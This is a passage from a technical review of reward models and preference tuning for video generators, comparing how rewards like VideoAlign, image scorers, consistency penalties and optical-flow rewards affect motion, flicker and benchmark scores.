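*McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary pairs and changes the loss. The team trained a reward model on 121,100 human-annotated videos from five public datasets. The model scores each quality of a clip separately before comparing two clips overall. Yang and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between its scores for object and camera motion and its scores for visual quality. Because a model produced these scores, the correlation may partly reflect what the network learned to associate with motion. It also doesn't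 show whether lively clips contain more defects or raters mark motion down.

Their correction compares the motion scores of the two clips. Let d be the winner's score for object motion minus the loser's, plus the same difference for camera motion. The weights are

w(winner) = 0.5 + σ(d)

w(loser) = 2 − w(winner)

and the DPO loss becomes

loss = −log σ( −β · [ w(winner)·e(winner) − w(loser)·e(loser) ] )

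If the two clips have the same motion scores, d is 0, both weights are 1, and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. The winner's weight drops to 0.62 if it is calmer by 2 points in total, and rises to 1.38 if it is livelier by 2 points.

The correction weakens the pull towards a calm winner, as intended. But the two weights must add up to 2, so the lively loser in the same pair gets a weight of 1.38, which pushes the generator away from that clip harder than ordinary DPO would. It is therefore not obvious from the loss alone that the correction should preserve motion.

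In their tests on VideoCrafter2, it did. Yang and colleagues relabeled the clips from *VideoDPO* with their own reward model and report these results:

| Version | Dynamic degree | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.50 | 80.44 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 81.93 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 38.65 | 82.81 |
| McSc, object motion only | 40.57 | 83.15 |
| McSc, both | 43.26 | 83.97 |

The first two rows repeat the figures from *VideoDPO*, including the doubtful starting value. The gap of almost 11 points between VideoDPO and the full method combines two changes, since McSc uses new labels and a new loss. A version with the new labels and ordinary DPO would separate their effects, but the comparison doesn't include one. The last three rows are easier to interpret. Correcting for both kinds of motion gave 2.7 points more than correcting for object motion alone and 4.6 more than correcting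 for camera motion alone.

Yang and colleagues also had people compare 100 groups of clips. Raters preferred McSc to VideoDPO for motion, visual quality and overall impression. The full method seems to have kept motion near its original level without making the clips less attractive, though it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

### The measurement that is missing

None of these studies directly measures how much visible damage raters will accept in exchange for more movement. A suitable experiment would vary the two separately, so that some lively clips are clean and some calm clips are flawed, and fit a model such as

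P(A beats B) = σ( a·(motion of A − motion of B) − b·(artifacts in A − artifacts in B) )

If a is zero, raters only avoid artifacts. If a is negative, they also prefer less motion for its own sake, and if it is positive, they prefer more. The ratio a/b is the number of extra artifacts they would accept for one more unit of motion.

Whether viewers prefer more motion surely depends on the prompt. They may well want a calm clip of a mountain lake and a lively one of a sprinter, and an average over both could come out near zero. The small correlations in VisionReward's data may hide such differences. Tam and colleagues tested whether 16 attributes of a video affected agreement on clean pairs, and only cartoon or 3D prompts reliably raised it. But this doesn't show whether people prefer more motion, because agreement only measures whether they share a preference.

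The instructions given to raters could matter as much. VideoAlign's annotation guidelines mentioned clear movement, while Wu and colleagues' labelers judged three qualities, none of which was clear movement. Researchers could test how much of the bias a sentence in the guidelines could remove by showing the same pairs to two groups of raters and reminding only one group to consider whether the requested action takes place. This experiment would cost much less than a training run.

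Differences between groups of raters are just as uncertain. Professional video creators might be more or less willing than general annotators to accept a blurred hand in a well-timed action shot. The public data from *TasteRoute* could provide a first answer, since it contains 3,128 clips with fault ratings and rankings from both groups. Researchers would still have to measure the motion in each clip and allow for differences in style between the 30 generator versions that made them.

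Participants in *GeneVA* (2025) marked up to five artifacts per video by type and location, then rated the video's visual quality and its match to the prompt. Combining these marks with optical flow could show how quickly artifacts increase with motion, and whether lively clips get lower ratings than calm ones with equally few marks. But participants rated videos one at a time, and people may weigh a flaw differently when a cleaner clip is beside it.

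## Training on scores given to single frames

Collecting human comparisons of videos is slow and expensive, so many developers have instead applied reward models built for still images to the frames of a video.

### Why developers borrow image rewards

Preference data for images are plentiful. According to Prabhudesai and colleagues, HPSv2 was trained on about 798,000 human choices between images and PickScore on 584,000. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues thought it too expensive to collect enough comparisons to train a video reward model. In *T2V-Turbo*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) knew of no public reward model trained on human preferences between videos. VideoAlign's set of video comparisons, much smaller than either image set, did not appear until 2025.

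Image rewards are also differentiable, so developers can tune a generator with the reward gradient. This takes little memory for one picture but a lot for a whole clip. In *DOLLAR*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured the memory needed to pass a gradient back through HPSv2 or PickScore. Twelve small frames took 12 GB, 64 took 48 GB, and a full clip of 128 took more than 90 GB. They avoided this by training a tiny network to predict the image reward's score directly from the latent. Most other projects score only a few frames.

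Scoring fewer frames saves memory and can also weaken the push towards stillness. But an average of frame scores ignores the order of the frames, as the earlier algebra showed, however few are scored. Only a term that depends on how frames relate to each other can give the generator feedback on movement or flicker.

### A score for the middle of the clip

InstructVideo, the method of Yuan and colleagues, tunes a generator called ModelScopeT2V by reward gradient. In their first experiments they scored the frames densely, and the motion became less continuous. They then scored one random frame from each of four segments, and weighted the central frames more to stop the twitching and colour jitter mentioned earlier. The formula is

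fᵢ = exp(−λ·|g(i) − F/2|)

R = (1/S) · Σᵢ fᵢ · r(frame g(i), prompt)

Here S is the number of segments, F is the number of frames, g(i) is the frame drawn from segment i, and λ is 1 by default.

These weights fall so steeply that the reward depends mostly on a single moment. Averaged over the random draws, the three frames nearest the centre carry about 80 percent of the weight, and the first and last quarters of the clip together carry less than 2 percent. The total weight also drops from 4 to about 0.54, making the reward roughly a seventh as strong.

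It is therefore unclear why the weights helped. Yuan and colleagues argue that equal weights push every frame's score to be equally high, but they also blame reward signals that are too dense or too strong. A test using equal weights scaled down to the same total would have separated the two explanations.

Their ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time, don't settle how those parts affect motion. When they compared HPSv2 scores across values of λ, the scores at 0.5, which spreads the weight more evenly, fell sharply and then rose again. They attribute the later rise to degraded videos. This shows that training became unstable, but HPSv2 cannot measure motion. They illustrate the effect on motion with one example, a white dog walking in a park in slow motion, and removing either the sparse sampling or the weights visibly damaged its movement. They did not measure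 motion or flicker, and the two people who compared the tuned model with the base model judged only video quality and match to the prompt.

InstructVideo also starts training from a real video with noise added, at 60 percent of the full noise level, and the generator only has to restore it. This may have protected motion, because the broad movement in the training clips comes largely from real footage, as it does in DenseDPO's matched pairs, and the reward mainly affects detail and colour. The reward still contains no information about time, so it gives the central frame the same score whether the frames around it show a smooth walk or a series of jumps.

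### Adding a model that takes in the whole clip

Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, VADER, applies image rewards to randomly chosen frames without any such weights. They recognised that this could make the frames identical or incoherent, but they did not see it happen and think pretraining prevents it. The tuning had a strong effect, raising the average aesthetic score on new prompts from 4.49 to 7.12. But their evidence consists of example clips and human comparisons of fidelity and match to the prompt. These tests might not reveal that a generator had lost a good deal of motion if its frames were not identical.

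For one task they used a reward that does depend on time. They made an image-to-video generator produce videos three times its usual length by feeding the last frame of each clip back in as the next starting image. Errors built up, and a teddy bear gradually lost its shape. To correct this, they used V-JEPA, a network trained without labels to predict hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. The reward is the negative of V-JEPA's prediction error, so a sudden deformation should lower it. But a still clip should be easy to predict, so the reward could also favour stillness.

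In *Video Consistency Distance*, Aoshima, Shinohara and Park (2025) tried the V-JEPA reward on two image-to-video generators. On Open-Sora, dynamic degree rose from 26.59 to 29.92, with overlapping margins of error, while subject consistency fell from 96.27 to 93.83. On Wan2.1, almost nothing changed. The reward did not make the clips stiller, but its effect on consistency was unclear, since the tuned Open-Sora clips scored higher for consistency on VideoScore and lower on VBench.

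The team behind *T2V-Turbo*, a different group from the one that studied video editing, combined an image reward with a video reward. They were distilling generators into faster versions, called students, that need only four to eight denoising steps. Their loss is

loss = distillation loss − β₁ · (image reward) − β₂ · (video reward)

The image reward is the sum of HPSv2.1 scores on six random frames. The video reward comes from a model trained to match videos with captions, not to predict preferences. Li and colleagues used InternVideo2 for the student of VideoCrafter2 and ViCLIP for the student of ModelScopeT2V. They also trained students with one reward or none, which makes this one of the better controlled comparisons:

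| Rewards used | Dynamic degree, VideoCrafter2 student | Dynamic degree, ModelScopeT2V student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50 | 46.11 |
| Image reward only | 47.50 | 38.33 |
| Video reward only | 25.00 | 55.00 |
| Both | 49.17 | 66.39 |

The image reward alone lowered dynamic degree by almost 8 points on one student and raised it by 5 on the other. With five clips for each of 72 prompts, the rise could easily be chance and the drop is borderline. The largest drop, 17.5 points, came from a video reward. A reward model can process every frame and still give a nearly motionless clip the top score for matching "a panda eating bamboo", so using the whole clip does not by itself prevent a loss of motion.

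The effects of the two rewards also aren't additive. On the VideoCrafter2 student, the video reward reduced motion when used alone, but adding it to the image reward made little difference. The dynamic degrees of 42.50 without rewards and 66.39 with both exactly match the VBench leaderboard's scores for the two original generators. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason for caution because the case for combining the rewards rests partly on those figures.

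### Scoring only the last frame

*Reward-Forcing* (January 2026) takes the idea of scoring a single moment to its limit. It tunes a version of Wan2.1 that makes video in chunks. The generator first learns from about 1,400 denoising paths produced by the original model, which teach it consistent movement but little texture. The gradient of ImageReward then improves the texture, with the loss

loss = −r(last frame)

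*Reward-Forcing* says that scoring random frames reduced motion by more than 10 points because ImageReward cannot judge movement between frames. But the last-frame version uses the same reward model, so this limitation cannot explain why that version did better.

A more convincing explanation is that only the frame average rewards holding a good frame. When the score depends on the last frame alone, a clip that keeps moving until it reaches a good final frame scores as high as one that shows that frame throughout. This removes the direct advantage of stillness but doesn't reward movement.

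Chunk-by-chunk generation may help too. The last frame depends on the chunks before it, so serious damage early in the clip is likely to lower that frame's score. The same network generates every chunk, so learning to produce better texture at the end of a clip can also improve texture at the beginning.

Some pressure towards stillness probably remains, because errors build up as a subject moves, and moving less is a safer way to reach a clean final frame. The earlier frames also aren't scored, so a running dog could shimmer for four seconds or change breed halfway through, and the clip would still get full marks if the dog looked good in the final frame. *Reward-Forcing* reports occasional inconsistencies in its videos, which it attributes to limited supervision from the original model.

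The evidence that this repair preserves motion is weak. *Reward-Forcing* reports the 10-point drop without exact scores. In its main results, the last-frame version has a dynamic degree of 81.94, compared with 72.22 for Self Forcing, a generator with a similar design that learns mainly by distillation. These values equal 59 and 52 clips out of 72, which suggests one clip per prompt. If so, the gap is seven clips, and a 10-point drop on the same test would also be about seven. *Reward-Forcing* also notes that motion tends to decline as distillation continues, so Self Forcing's longer distillation may explain its lower score.

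### Staying close to the starting image

Image rewards cause an additional problem in image-to-video generation, where the user supplies the first frame. In preliminary experiments, Aoshima and colleagues found that tuning on HPSv2, PickScore or an aesthetic scorer made the later frames look drastically different from the starting image. They replaced these rewards with a penalty for departing from that image, the Video Consistency Distance. For a randomly chosen frame xᵢ in a clip of N frames that starts with x₁, it is

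VCD = ((N − i + 1)/N) · [ W(A₁, Aᵢ) + W(P₁, Pᵢ) ]

An image network turns each frame into a set of features, and a Fourier transform splits those features into waves. A holds the strength of each wave, and P holds its offset. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one collection must shift to match those in another, regardless of where each value came from.

The aim is to penalize changes in appearance more than movement. If a whole picture slides sideways and wraps round at the edge, the wave strengths stay the same and only the offsets change, even though a pixel-by-pixel comparison would show a large difference. Real movement can change the strengths too, because a person who turns round reveals new surfaces.

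A frozen clip still gets the best possible score, since its distance from the first frame is zero. Aoshima and colleagues included the factor (N − i + 1)/N to prevent still videos. It reduces the penalty for later changes, falling from nearly 1 at the second frame to 1/N at the last, but it leaves a distance of zero unchanged.

In the training runs, motion did fall:

| Generator | Dynamic degree | Camera motion | Flicker score |
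|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 26.59 | 33.79 | 98.98 |
| Open-Sora with VCD | 17.56 | 24.64 | 99.21 |
| Wan2.1 | 43.82 | 22.28 | 97.90 |
| Wan2.1 with VCD | 39.27 | 20.31 | 98.18 |

Open-Sora lost about a third of its dynamic clips. The camera-motion score measures whether a clip follows the camera movement described in the prompt, so users had requested some of the lost motion. The changes on Wan2.1 were smaller, and the margins of error for dynamic degree overlap. The higher flicker scores could reflect steadier pictures or less movement.

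Simpler distances reduced movement much more. Replacing the Wasserstein distance with a squared-error type of distance lowered Open-Sora's dynamic degree to 0.00. Keeping the Wasserstein distance but leaving out the Fourier transform lowered it to 2.11. These results come from trained generators, not artificially frozen clips, so a reward for resembling the first frame can remove practically all large movement.

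The time factor did not clearly increase movement. VideoScore's rating for the amount of movement was 2.73 for the base model, 2.78 after tuning without the factor and 2.69 after tuning with it. The factor did improve the ratings for visual quality and consistency. Tuning without it may have damaged the clips in ways that raised the movement rating.

Fifteen people compared the Open-Sora clips before and after tuning. On one of the three test sets, they judged the tuned clip more consistent in 33 percent of comparisons and the original in 9 percent, with ties in the rest. On that set, they also found the movement about equally natural and slightly preferred the tuned clips for matching the prompt. The lost motion did not seem to bother them much, though a clip that hardly moved could still do well on the movement question. That question was about how natural the movement was, not how much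 there was, and Aoshima and colleagues encouraged the evaluators to ignore the prompt when answering it.

This distance contains some information about time because it measures how far a frame differs from the start. But it doesn't compare neighbouring frames, so it cannot distinguish a smooth turn from a sudden jump to the same pose.

### Measured flicker and an unexpected rise in motion

There is less evidence that image rewards cause flicker than the number of warnings suggests. Yuan and colleagues saw flicker in their clips but did not measure it, and Prabhudesai and colleagues only mentioned incoherent frames as a possibility. The most useful measurements come from the two distillation projects, which report VBench's flicker score with and without an image reward. A lower score means more change between neighbouring frames.

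| Student and image reward | Flicker score without reward | Flicker score with reward |
|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2, HPSv2.1 | 99.06 | 97.50 |
| ModelScopeT2V, HPSv2.1 | 98.51 | 98.46 |
| CogVideoX variant, HPSv2, long prompts | 95.79 | 96.80 |
| CogVideoX variant, PickScore, long prompts | 95.79 | 95.85 |
| CogVideoX variant, HPSv2, short prompts | 96.55 | 96.50 |
| CogVideoX variant, PickScore, short prompts | 96.55 | 95.29 |

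The first two rows come from Li and colleagues and the others from Ding and colleagues. Only two of the six comparisons show a clear increase in flicker.

On the VideoCrafter2 student, the average change per pixel rose from 2.4 to 6.4 brightness levels out of 255. Ordinary movement should account for little of this, since the test uses still scenes. Sharpness could account for some of it, since the reward raised imaging quality from 52.72 to 72.91, and a tiny shift changes more pixel values in a sharp picture than in a blurred one. But the video reward alone raised imaging quality to 65.75 with an average change of only 3.1 levels, so real flicker is the more likely explanation for most of the increase.

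The other increase in flicker may have been part of a broader failure. On short prompts, the student tuned with PickScore also became much worse at following the prompt, and its semantic score fell from 76.67 to 60.04. On long, detailed prompts, it flickered no more than the version without the reward.

Ding and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence that image rewards don't always suppress motion. On long prompts, dynamic degree rose from 58.61 without a reward to 85.56 with HPSv2 and 94.44 with PickScore. By contrast, Meituan's LongCat-Video team saw static outputs when it trained with HPSv3.

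The student trained without a reward may have been an unusually low baseline. It used four denoising steps, while students distilled by the same method to use one and two steps scored 86.39 and 93.33. The original generator scored 99.44. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from recovering motion that this student had lost.

Human raters preferred the original generator's motion to that of a student tuned with PickScore, even though the student had a higher VBench total. Ding and colleagues conclude that PickScore improves visual quality but probably makes motion worse. In their human comparisons, tuning with HPSv2 improved both motion and visual quality.

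*Reward-Forcing* has a lower flicker score than Self Forcing (97.88 against 99.05), but the two generators were also trained differently, so the image reward may not be the cause. Image rewards may make moving hands or hair shimmer, but this is still a prediction, and VBench's standard flicker test cannot check it.

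## Training on scores given to whole videos

A video reward receives frames in order, so in principle it can score a clip higher for a well-made jump and lower for shimmer. In the clearest test of whether this protects motion during tuning, Choi and colleagues trained a generator with VideoAlign alone, and it ended up producing videos with almost no motion.

### From 39 moving clips to two

They tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 with velocity matching, their method of weighting the ordinary flow-matching loss by reward. For each prompt, the generator made eight clips of about 3.5 seconds. By default there was no anchor, and the generator ran without guidance in both training and testing. The comparison covers three rewards:

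| Reward | Dynamic degree | Moving clips out of 72 | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model without guidance) | 54.17 | 39 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign, all three scores | 2.78 | 2 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 replacing visual quality | 5.56 | 4 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus a reward for optical flow | 75.00 | 54 | 84.13 |

With one clip per prompt, each dynamic degree is calculated from only 72 clips, but a drop from 39 to 2 is far too large to be chance. The 70 clips that failed the test were not necessarily frozen, because a woman slowly turning her head could move too little to pass.

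The second mixture is more dangerous in practice because its VBench total hides the loss of motion. VideoAlign alone lowered the total by five points, which would have alerted a developer to a problem. Lost motion accounts for about 3.2 of those points under the leaderboard's weights. With HPSv3 in the mixture, lost motion still lowered the total by 3.0 points, but gains on the other measures added 7.4. The total therefore rose well above the base model's, even though only four clips passed the motion test.

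By the same arithmetic, raising dynamic degree from 5.56 to 75.00 in the last row adds 4.3 points to the total. The total rose by only 3.7, so the other measures together lowered it by about half a point. The flow reward uses nearly the same measurement as dynamic degree, so this run shows that the loss of motion was avoidable, but not that the added movement looked good.

Replacing VideoAlign's visual-quality score with HPSv3, an image reward, changed the result by two clips, so the visual-quality score was not necessary for the loss of motion. Both mixtures contain VideoAlign's motion-quality and text-alignment scores. Motion quality is the likelier cause, since it does not depend on the prompt and rose when Li and colleagues froze edited videos. But HPSv3 may have caused the loss in the second mixture, as Meituan also saw static outputs when it trained with that reward. A run with text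 alignment and HPSv3 but no motion-quality score would help to separate the effects of HPSv3 and motion quality.

### Why VideoAlign's earlier test gave no warning

The collapse is surprising because VideoAlign had favoured moving clips over static copies about four times out of five in the test by Wu and colleagues. But a generator in training can earn a higher score than a static copy would by producing a calm clip with clean hands and just enough movement to match the prompt.

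The prompts differed too. Wu and colleagues selected theirs for action, while Choi and colleagues trained on 48,998 unfiltered general prompts, so text alignment probably had fewer chances to penalize missing movement.

The base model's low quality without guidance may also have given calm clips an unusually large scoring advantage. Without guidance, the model averaged 0.35 on motion quality and 1.85 on HPSv3, compared with 0.97 and 7.85 with guidance. A generator that makes many visible errors can improve its scores more by reducing motion. This is a guess, but if it is right, a generator that starts with fewer errors should lose less motion.

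Wan2.1 could also score highly on VideoAlign with moving clips, but it needed an extra reward to do so. The run with the flow reward ended with a motion-quality score of 1.86, higher than the base model's with or without guidance.

### Two base models, two verdicts

Other tuned versions of Wan2.1 in the same comparison show no collapse. They gained or lost motion depending on whether they are compared with the base model run with or without guidance, which raises its dynamic degree from 54.17 to 65.28.

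| Tuned version | Dynamic degree | Change from unguided base | Change from guided base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 55.56 | +1.4 | −9.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 58.33 | +4.2 | −7.0 |
| RAM | 61.11 | +6.9 | −4.2 |
| DiffusionNFT | 63.89 | +9.7 | −1.4 |
| Velocity matching, VideoAlign with HPSv3 | 5.56 | −48.6 | −59.7 |

RAM and DiffusionNFT are two other methods that apply the reward directly to the velocity loss. Every version except the last showed more motion in one comparison and less in the other. Most of these changes are also small enough to be due to chance in a test of 72 clips.

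The DanceGRPO figure needs particular care, since Choi and colleagues took it from the paper on another method, TaRoS. That figure comes from clips made with guidance and 50 random denoising steps, whereas their own tuned models used neither guidance nor random steps. The fairer comparison is therefore with a guided base model, but it should be one run under the TaRoS paper's settings. The apparent loss of seven points mixes two test protocols. (The VideoAlign scores listed for DanceGRPO are even less comparable, because they come from a different set of prompts.)

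The DiffusionNFT and RAM results also provide little evidence about VideoAlign alone, because on SkyReels-I2V, the image-to-video generator, both methods used the full mixture, including the flow reward. They probably did so on Wan2.1 too, although the paper states it only for SkyReels. If so, their modest gains came from training that already rewarded movement.

In a further SkyReels experiment, at the generator's native resolution, the choice of baseline determines whether tuning appears to raise or lower dynamic degree. The score was 54.10 without guidance, 38.62 with guidance and 49.19 after tuning. Choi and colleagues describe this as an improvement over the guided model, a gain of almost 11 points. But the tuned generator runs without guidance, and it scored about 5 points lower than the unguided model.

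Both comparisons are legitimate. Using the same guidance setting before and after tuning shows what tuning did to the generator, while comparing the tuned model with the base model as people normally run it, usually with guidance, shows what users would gain or lose by switching.

Tuning may also teach a generator to imitate guidance. DiffusionNFT and RAM ended within about four points of the guided base model on both Wan2.1 and SkyReels, although guidance raises motion on the first and lowers it on the second. Four runs are too few to establish this, but they suggest that some changes in motion come from imitating guidance rather than from a reward that favors calm clips. Tuning the same generator with a reward unrelated to motion would help test this.

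### A higher motion score without a measure of motion

The original DanceGRPO paper, by Xue and colleagues, reports large gains in VideoAlign's motion quality score, which people sometimes take as reassurance about motion. The score rose 181 percent on HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video generator, from 1.37 to 3.85, and 91 percent on SkyReels-I2V.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on comparisons learns differences between clips, so its zero point is arbitrary. If every score were 10 points higher, the same gain on HunyuanVideo would be 22 percent.

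More importantly, the score was also the training reward, and the paper has no separate measure of how much the clips moved. Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on visual quality and motion quality but left out text alignment, the only part of VideoAlign that depends on the prompt, because its scores were unstable. On SkyReels they used motion quality alone, reasoning that the starting image already determines how the clip looks and how well it matches the text. But a starting image of a runner doesn't determine whether she runs in the clip, though it may determine her face and clothes.

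This choice of rewards creates a clear risk of motion suppression, but it doesn't show that any occurred. Artists consistently preferred the tuned clips in evaluations with 200 prompts per generator. That is good evidence that the clips improved overall, but they may still have lost some movement.

It may have helped that Xue and colleagues gave VideoAlign more frames per second than usual, which they did to make training more stable. In *IsoVRBench*, extra frames made VideoAlign's motion-quality score better at detecting stutter, although stutter is a different fault from smooth, slow movement.

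### Rewards that assume a rigid scene

A reward computed on the whole clip can still penalize movement by design. World-R1 and VideoGPA, two methods for making generated scenes 3D-consistent, both score how well a single rigid 3D model fits the video. This favours scenes in which only the camera moves, for the reason shown in the earlier algebra.

Ban and colleagues tested the effect on three generators that make video in chunks. World-R1 and VideoGPA were originally built for generators that process all frames together, so the team reproduced both methods with the same training system and prompts it used for its own method, Stream4D. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared each tuned clip with the base model's clip for the same prompt. It gave 1 if the subject's movement was preserved, 0.5 if it was reduced and 0 if it was mostly lost. The team instructed it to ignore camera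 pans and texture flicker, and had it judge every pair in both orders.

These are the averages over 500 prompts selected for prominent motion:

| Generator and clip length | World-R1 | VideoGPA | Stream4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing, 5 seconds | 0.832 | 0.737 | 0.833 |
| Causal Forcing, 5 seconds | 0.676 | 0.706 | 0.765 |
| LongLive, 10.3 seconds | 0.498 | 0.306 | 0.706 |

A score of 0.498 could mean that nearly every clip moved somewhat less, or that half the clips kept their motion and the rest lost it, so it shouldn't be read as half the motion remaining. The 0.706 for Stream4D also indicates a loss in some clips, even though Stream4D's reward includes a term for motion.

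The size of the loss depended strongly on the generator. World-R1 matched Stream4D on Self Forcing but fell far behind on LongLive. LongLive's longer clips may explain part of the gap, since a scene that goes still early can stay still in every later chunk. But LongLive differs from the other two generators in more than clip length, and the experiment didn't vary length separately.

Five human raters confirmed the ranking on LongLive. They made 50 comparisons for each pair of methods and chose the clip with more natural motion. A tie counted as half a win. Stream4D won 72 percent against World-R1 and 87 percent against VideoGPA. It won only 43 percent against the untuned generator, whereas the Gemini judge gave it 63 percent on the same prompts. With 50 comparisons, 43 percent is compatible with an even split, but the gap between the human and Gemini results suggests that Gemini overrated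 Stream4D.

Replacing the rigid model with one that allows movement was not enough by itself. When Ban and colleagues left out Stream4D's motion term, the preservation score fell to between 0.34 and 0.45 on the three generators.

### VideoAlign prefers the stiller generator

In the same study, Ban and colleagues used VideoAlign only for evaluation. Its scores therefore show how it responds to clips from a generator that has already lost motion through training, which the tests with altered clips could not show.

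LongLive tuned with VideoGPA had a motion-preservation score of only 0.136 on 500 randomly chosen prompts. It also won only 9.8 percent of the Gemini judge's comparisons with the original, where a win required the tuned clip to be more consistent while keeping the original's motion. Yet its overall VideoAlign score was higher than the untuned generator's in 67.0 percent of cases, and its motion-quality score was higher in 63.6 percent.

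A developer who used VideoAlign to check whether tuning had damaged motion would therefore have seen an improvement. These clips came straight from a generator, so artificial stuttering or copied frames can't explain the result. VideoAlign may have rewarded cleaner shapes rather than stillness itself, but training on its scores would push the generator toward less motion either way.

The prompts also matter, because most of the random ones called for little movement and a calm clip often matched them. On the prompts with prominent motion, VideoGPA's LongLive clips won on VideoAlign's motion-quality score only 47.6 percent of the time. However, Ban and colleagues used a different VideoGPA recipe for that set, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. World-R1 used the same recipe for both sets, and its LongLive clips still won on motion quality 67.6 percent of the time on the prompts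 with prominent motion, despite a preservation score of 0.498.

### Longer training and many questions

A reward can help early in training and do harm later, once the generator has made the easy improvements and starts to exploit the scorer's mistakes. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) tracked several rewards over long training runs to see when this happens. All the runs started from the small Wan2.1 model and were measured by their overall score on VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark that covers creativity, common sense, control, human fidelity and physics.

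With PickScore, an image reward, the score soon fell far below the base model's. Evaluating the whole clip with VideoAlign delayed this decline but did not prevent it. The same score rose at first, peaked around step 500 and then gradually fell.

The alternative in *Diffusion-DRF* uses a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without training it on human preferences. The method works in four steps:

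1. A language model breaks the caption of a real video into objects, actions and relations, and turns them into yes-or-no questions about text alignment, physical plausibility and visual quality.
2. The vision-language model answers the questions about physics and visual quality for the real video, with short explanations. The training set keeps only examples in which every reference answer is yes.
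3. The generator makes a new clip from the caption, and the frozen vision-language model receives 10 of its 49 frames. For questions about physics and quality, it also receives 10 frames of the real video.
4. Training changes the generator so that the reference answers and explanations become more probable, passing the gradient back through the last four denoising steps.

The best version from each run scored as follows:

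| Reward | Diversity | VBench-2.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| Many questions with explanations | 64.4 | 55.38 |
| One general question about the prompt | – | 53.70 |
| VideoAlign | 52.4 | 53.55 |
| None (base model) | 58.6 | 52.99 |
| PickScore | 29.5 | 49.62 |

The version with many questions stayed above the base model throughout the plotted training period. It performed best at step 1,500, but it too collapsed after about 3,000 steps. Using a vision-language model was not enough for this stability, since the version with only one question, whether the video matched the prompt, declined much as VideoAlign did.

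Asking about only one kind of quality also failed. The model scored 52.15 with questions about text alignment alone, 52.45 with visual quality alone and 51.81 with physics alone, all below the base model. Combining any two of the three gave a score above the base model's. This supports the idea that one set of questions can detect shortcuts that another misses.

The number of frames the scorer received mattered just as much. The tuned generator scored 50.83 with two frames and 52.19 with six, both below the base model. Tuning clearly helped only with eight or more. A scorer meant to judge a whole video may therefore receive too few frames to give useful feedback. Ten were enough for these 49-frame clips but could miss much of the action in a longer video.

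The real videos were essential. The score was 53.15 without them and 53.06 with real videos from unrelated captions, both close enough to the base model's score that the differences could be chance. Neither the explanations nor the real videos added much alone, but together they produced almost the entire gain. A real clip of a dog running may make missing or implausible movement easier to notice, although *Diffusion-DRF* did not test this directly.

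None of these results measures the amount of movement. Related scores in VBench-2.0 show no sign of a loss. The camera-motion score was 20.68 for the base model, 23.15 with VideoAlign and 24.69 with many questions, and the scores for motion rationality also rose slightly. But these figures come from the best version of each run. If VideoAlign suppressed motion mainly after step 500, the earlier version chosen for scoring would not show it. Measuring dynamic degree at regular intervals, especially on the declining part of VideoAlign's curve, would show whether this happened.

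### One reward, several optimizers

The SkyReels results from Choi and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the tuning method. DiffusionNFT, RAM and velocity matching all used the same mixture of VideoAlign, HPSv3 and a flow reward:

| Version of SkyReels-I2V | Dynamic degree | Motion quality | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without guidance | 64.63 | 0.06 | 3.18 |
| Base model with guidance | 47.97 | 0.21 | 4.56 |
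| Flow-GRPO | 41.46 | −0.47 | −1.85 |
| DiffusionNFT | 47.56 | 0.61 | 6.43 |
| RAM | 51.22 | 0.49 | 6.57 |
| Velocity matching | 72.36 | 0.41 | 6.03 |

Compared with the unguided model, DiffusionNFT lost 17 points of dynamic degree and RAM lost 13, while velocity matching gained 8. Among these three methods, those with less movement had higher motion-quality scores. They seem to have balanced the same rewards differently. On Wan2.1, however, velocity matching had both the most movement and the highest motion quality, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

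RAM's loss keeps the generator close to the frozen base model during training. The motion in its videos still did not stay at the starting level, even with a flow reward in the mixture.

Flow-GRPO reduced motion even more, but its motion-quality and HPSv3 scores also fell, which looks like failed training rather than reward hacking. On Wan2.1, it barely changed motion or those two scores. A run that hardly improves its reward is not evidence that the reward is safe for motion, because the generator has not yet exploited the reward.

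The choice of reward is the best-supported cause of large losses of motion. In the Wan2.1 comparison, adding a flow reward raised the number of moving clips from 4 to 54. The SkyReels and World-R1 results suggest that the optimizer and the generator can each shift the outcome by a further 20 points or more on the scales used here, though nearly all of these are single training runs. The baseline affects only the reported size of a change. It can reverse the conclusion drawn from a difference of five or ten points, but it cannot explain a fall from 54 to 3.

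The effect of training length is the least certain. In *Diffusion-DRF*, the VideoAlign run reached its best score after the generator had made about 8,000 training clips. The default Wan2.1 run by Choi and colleagues used about 23,000, which might help explain why VideoAlign did much more damage there. But the two projects used different optimizers, and the generator learns more per clip from a reward gradient than from a single score. A fairer comparison would plot dynamic degree against the reward reached, to distinguish a method that preserves motion from one that has learned less.

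## Rewarding motion directly

Adding a reward for optical flow raised the number of moving clips from 4 to 54 in the Wan2.1 comparison. That reward is a short formula, so one can derive which videos would get the maximum score, including some that nobody would want to watch. Other motion rewards are harder to exploit because they also measure how smoothly things move or replace the formula with a network trained on real footage.

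### A capped reward for optical flow

Choi and colleagues take eight pairs of neighbouring frames, spread evenly over a clip of 53 frames, and estimate the flow in each pair with RAFT. Let mₖ be the average flow of the fastest 5 percent of pixels in pair k. The reward is

R = average over the 8 pairs of min(mₖ/τ, 1), where τ = 6 × min(H, W) / 256

At 480 × 832, τ is 11.25 pixels. A pair with 9 pixels of movement gets a reward of 0.8, and a pair with more than 11.25 gets 1, so very fast motion brings no extra reward. Below the cap, the reward rises steadily with movement, so training can favour the clip that moves most even when all the clips are nearly still.

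If the whole picture jumps 12 pixels left and right on alternate frames, the clip gets the maximum score, higher than a clip of a runner whose legs move 9 pixels per frame.

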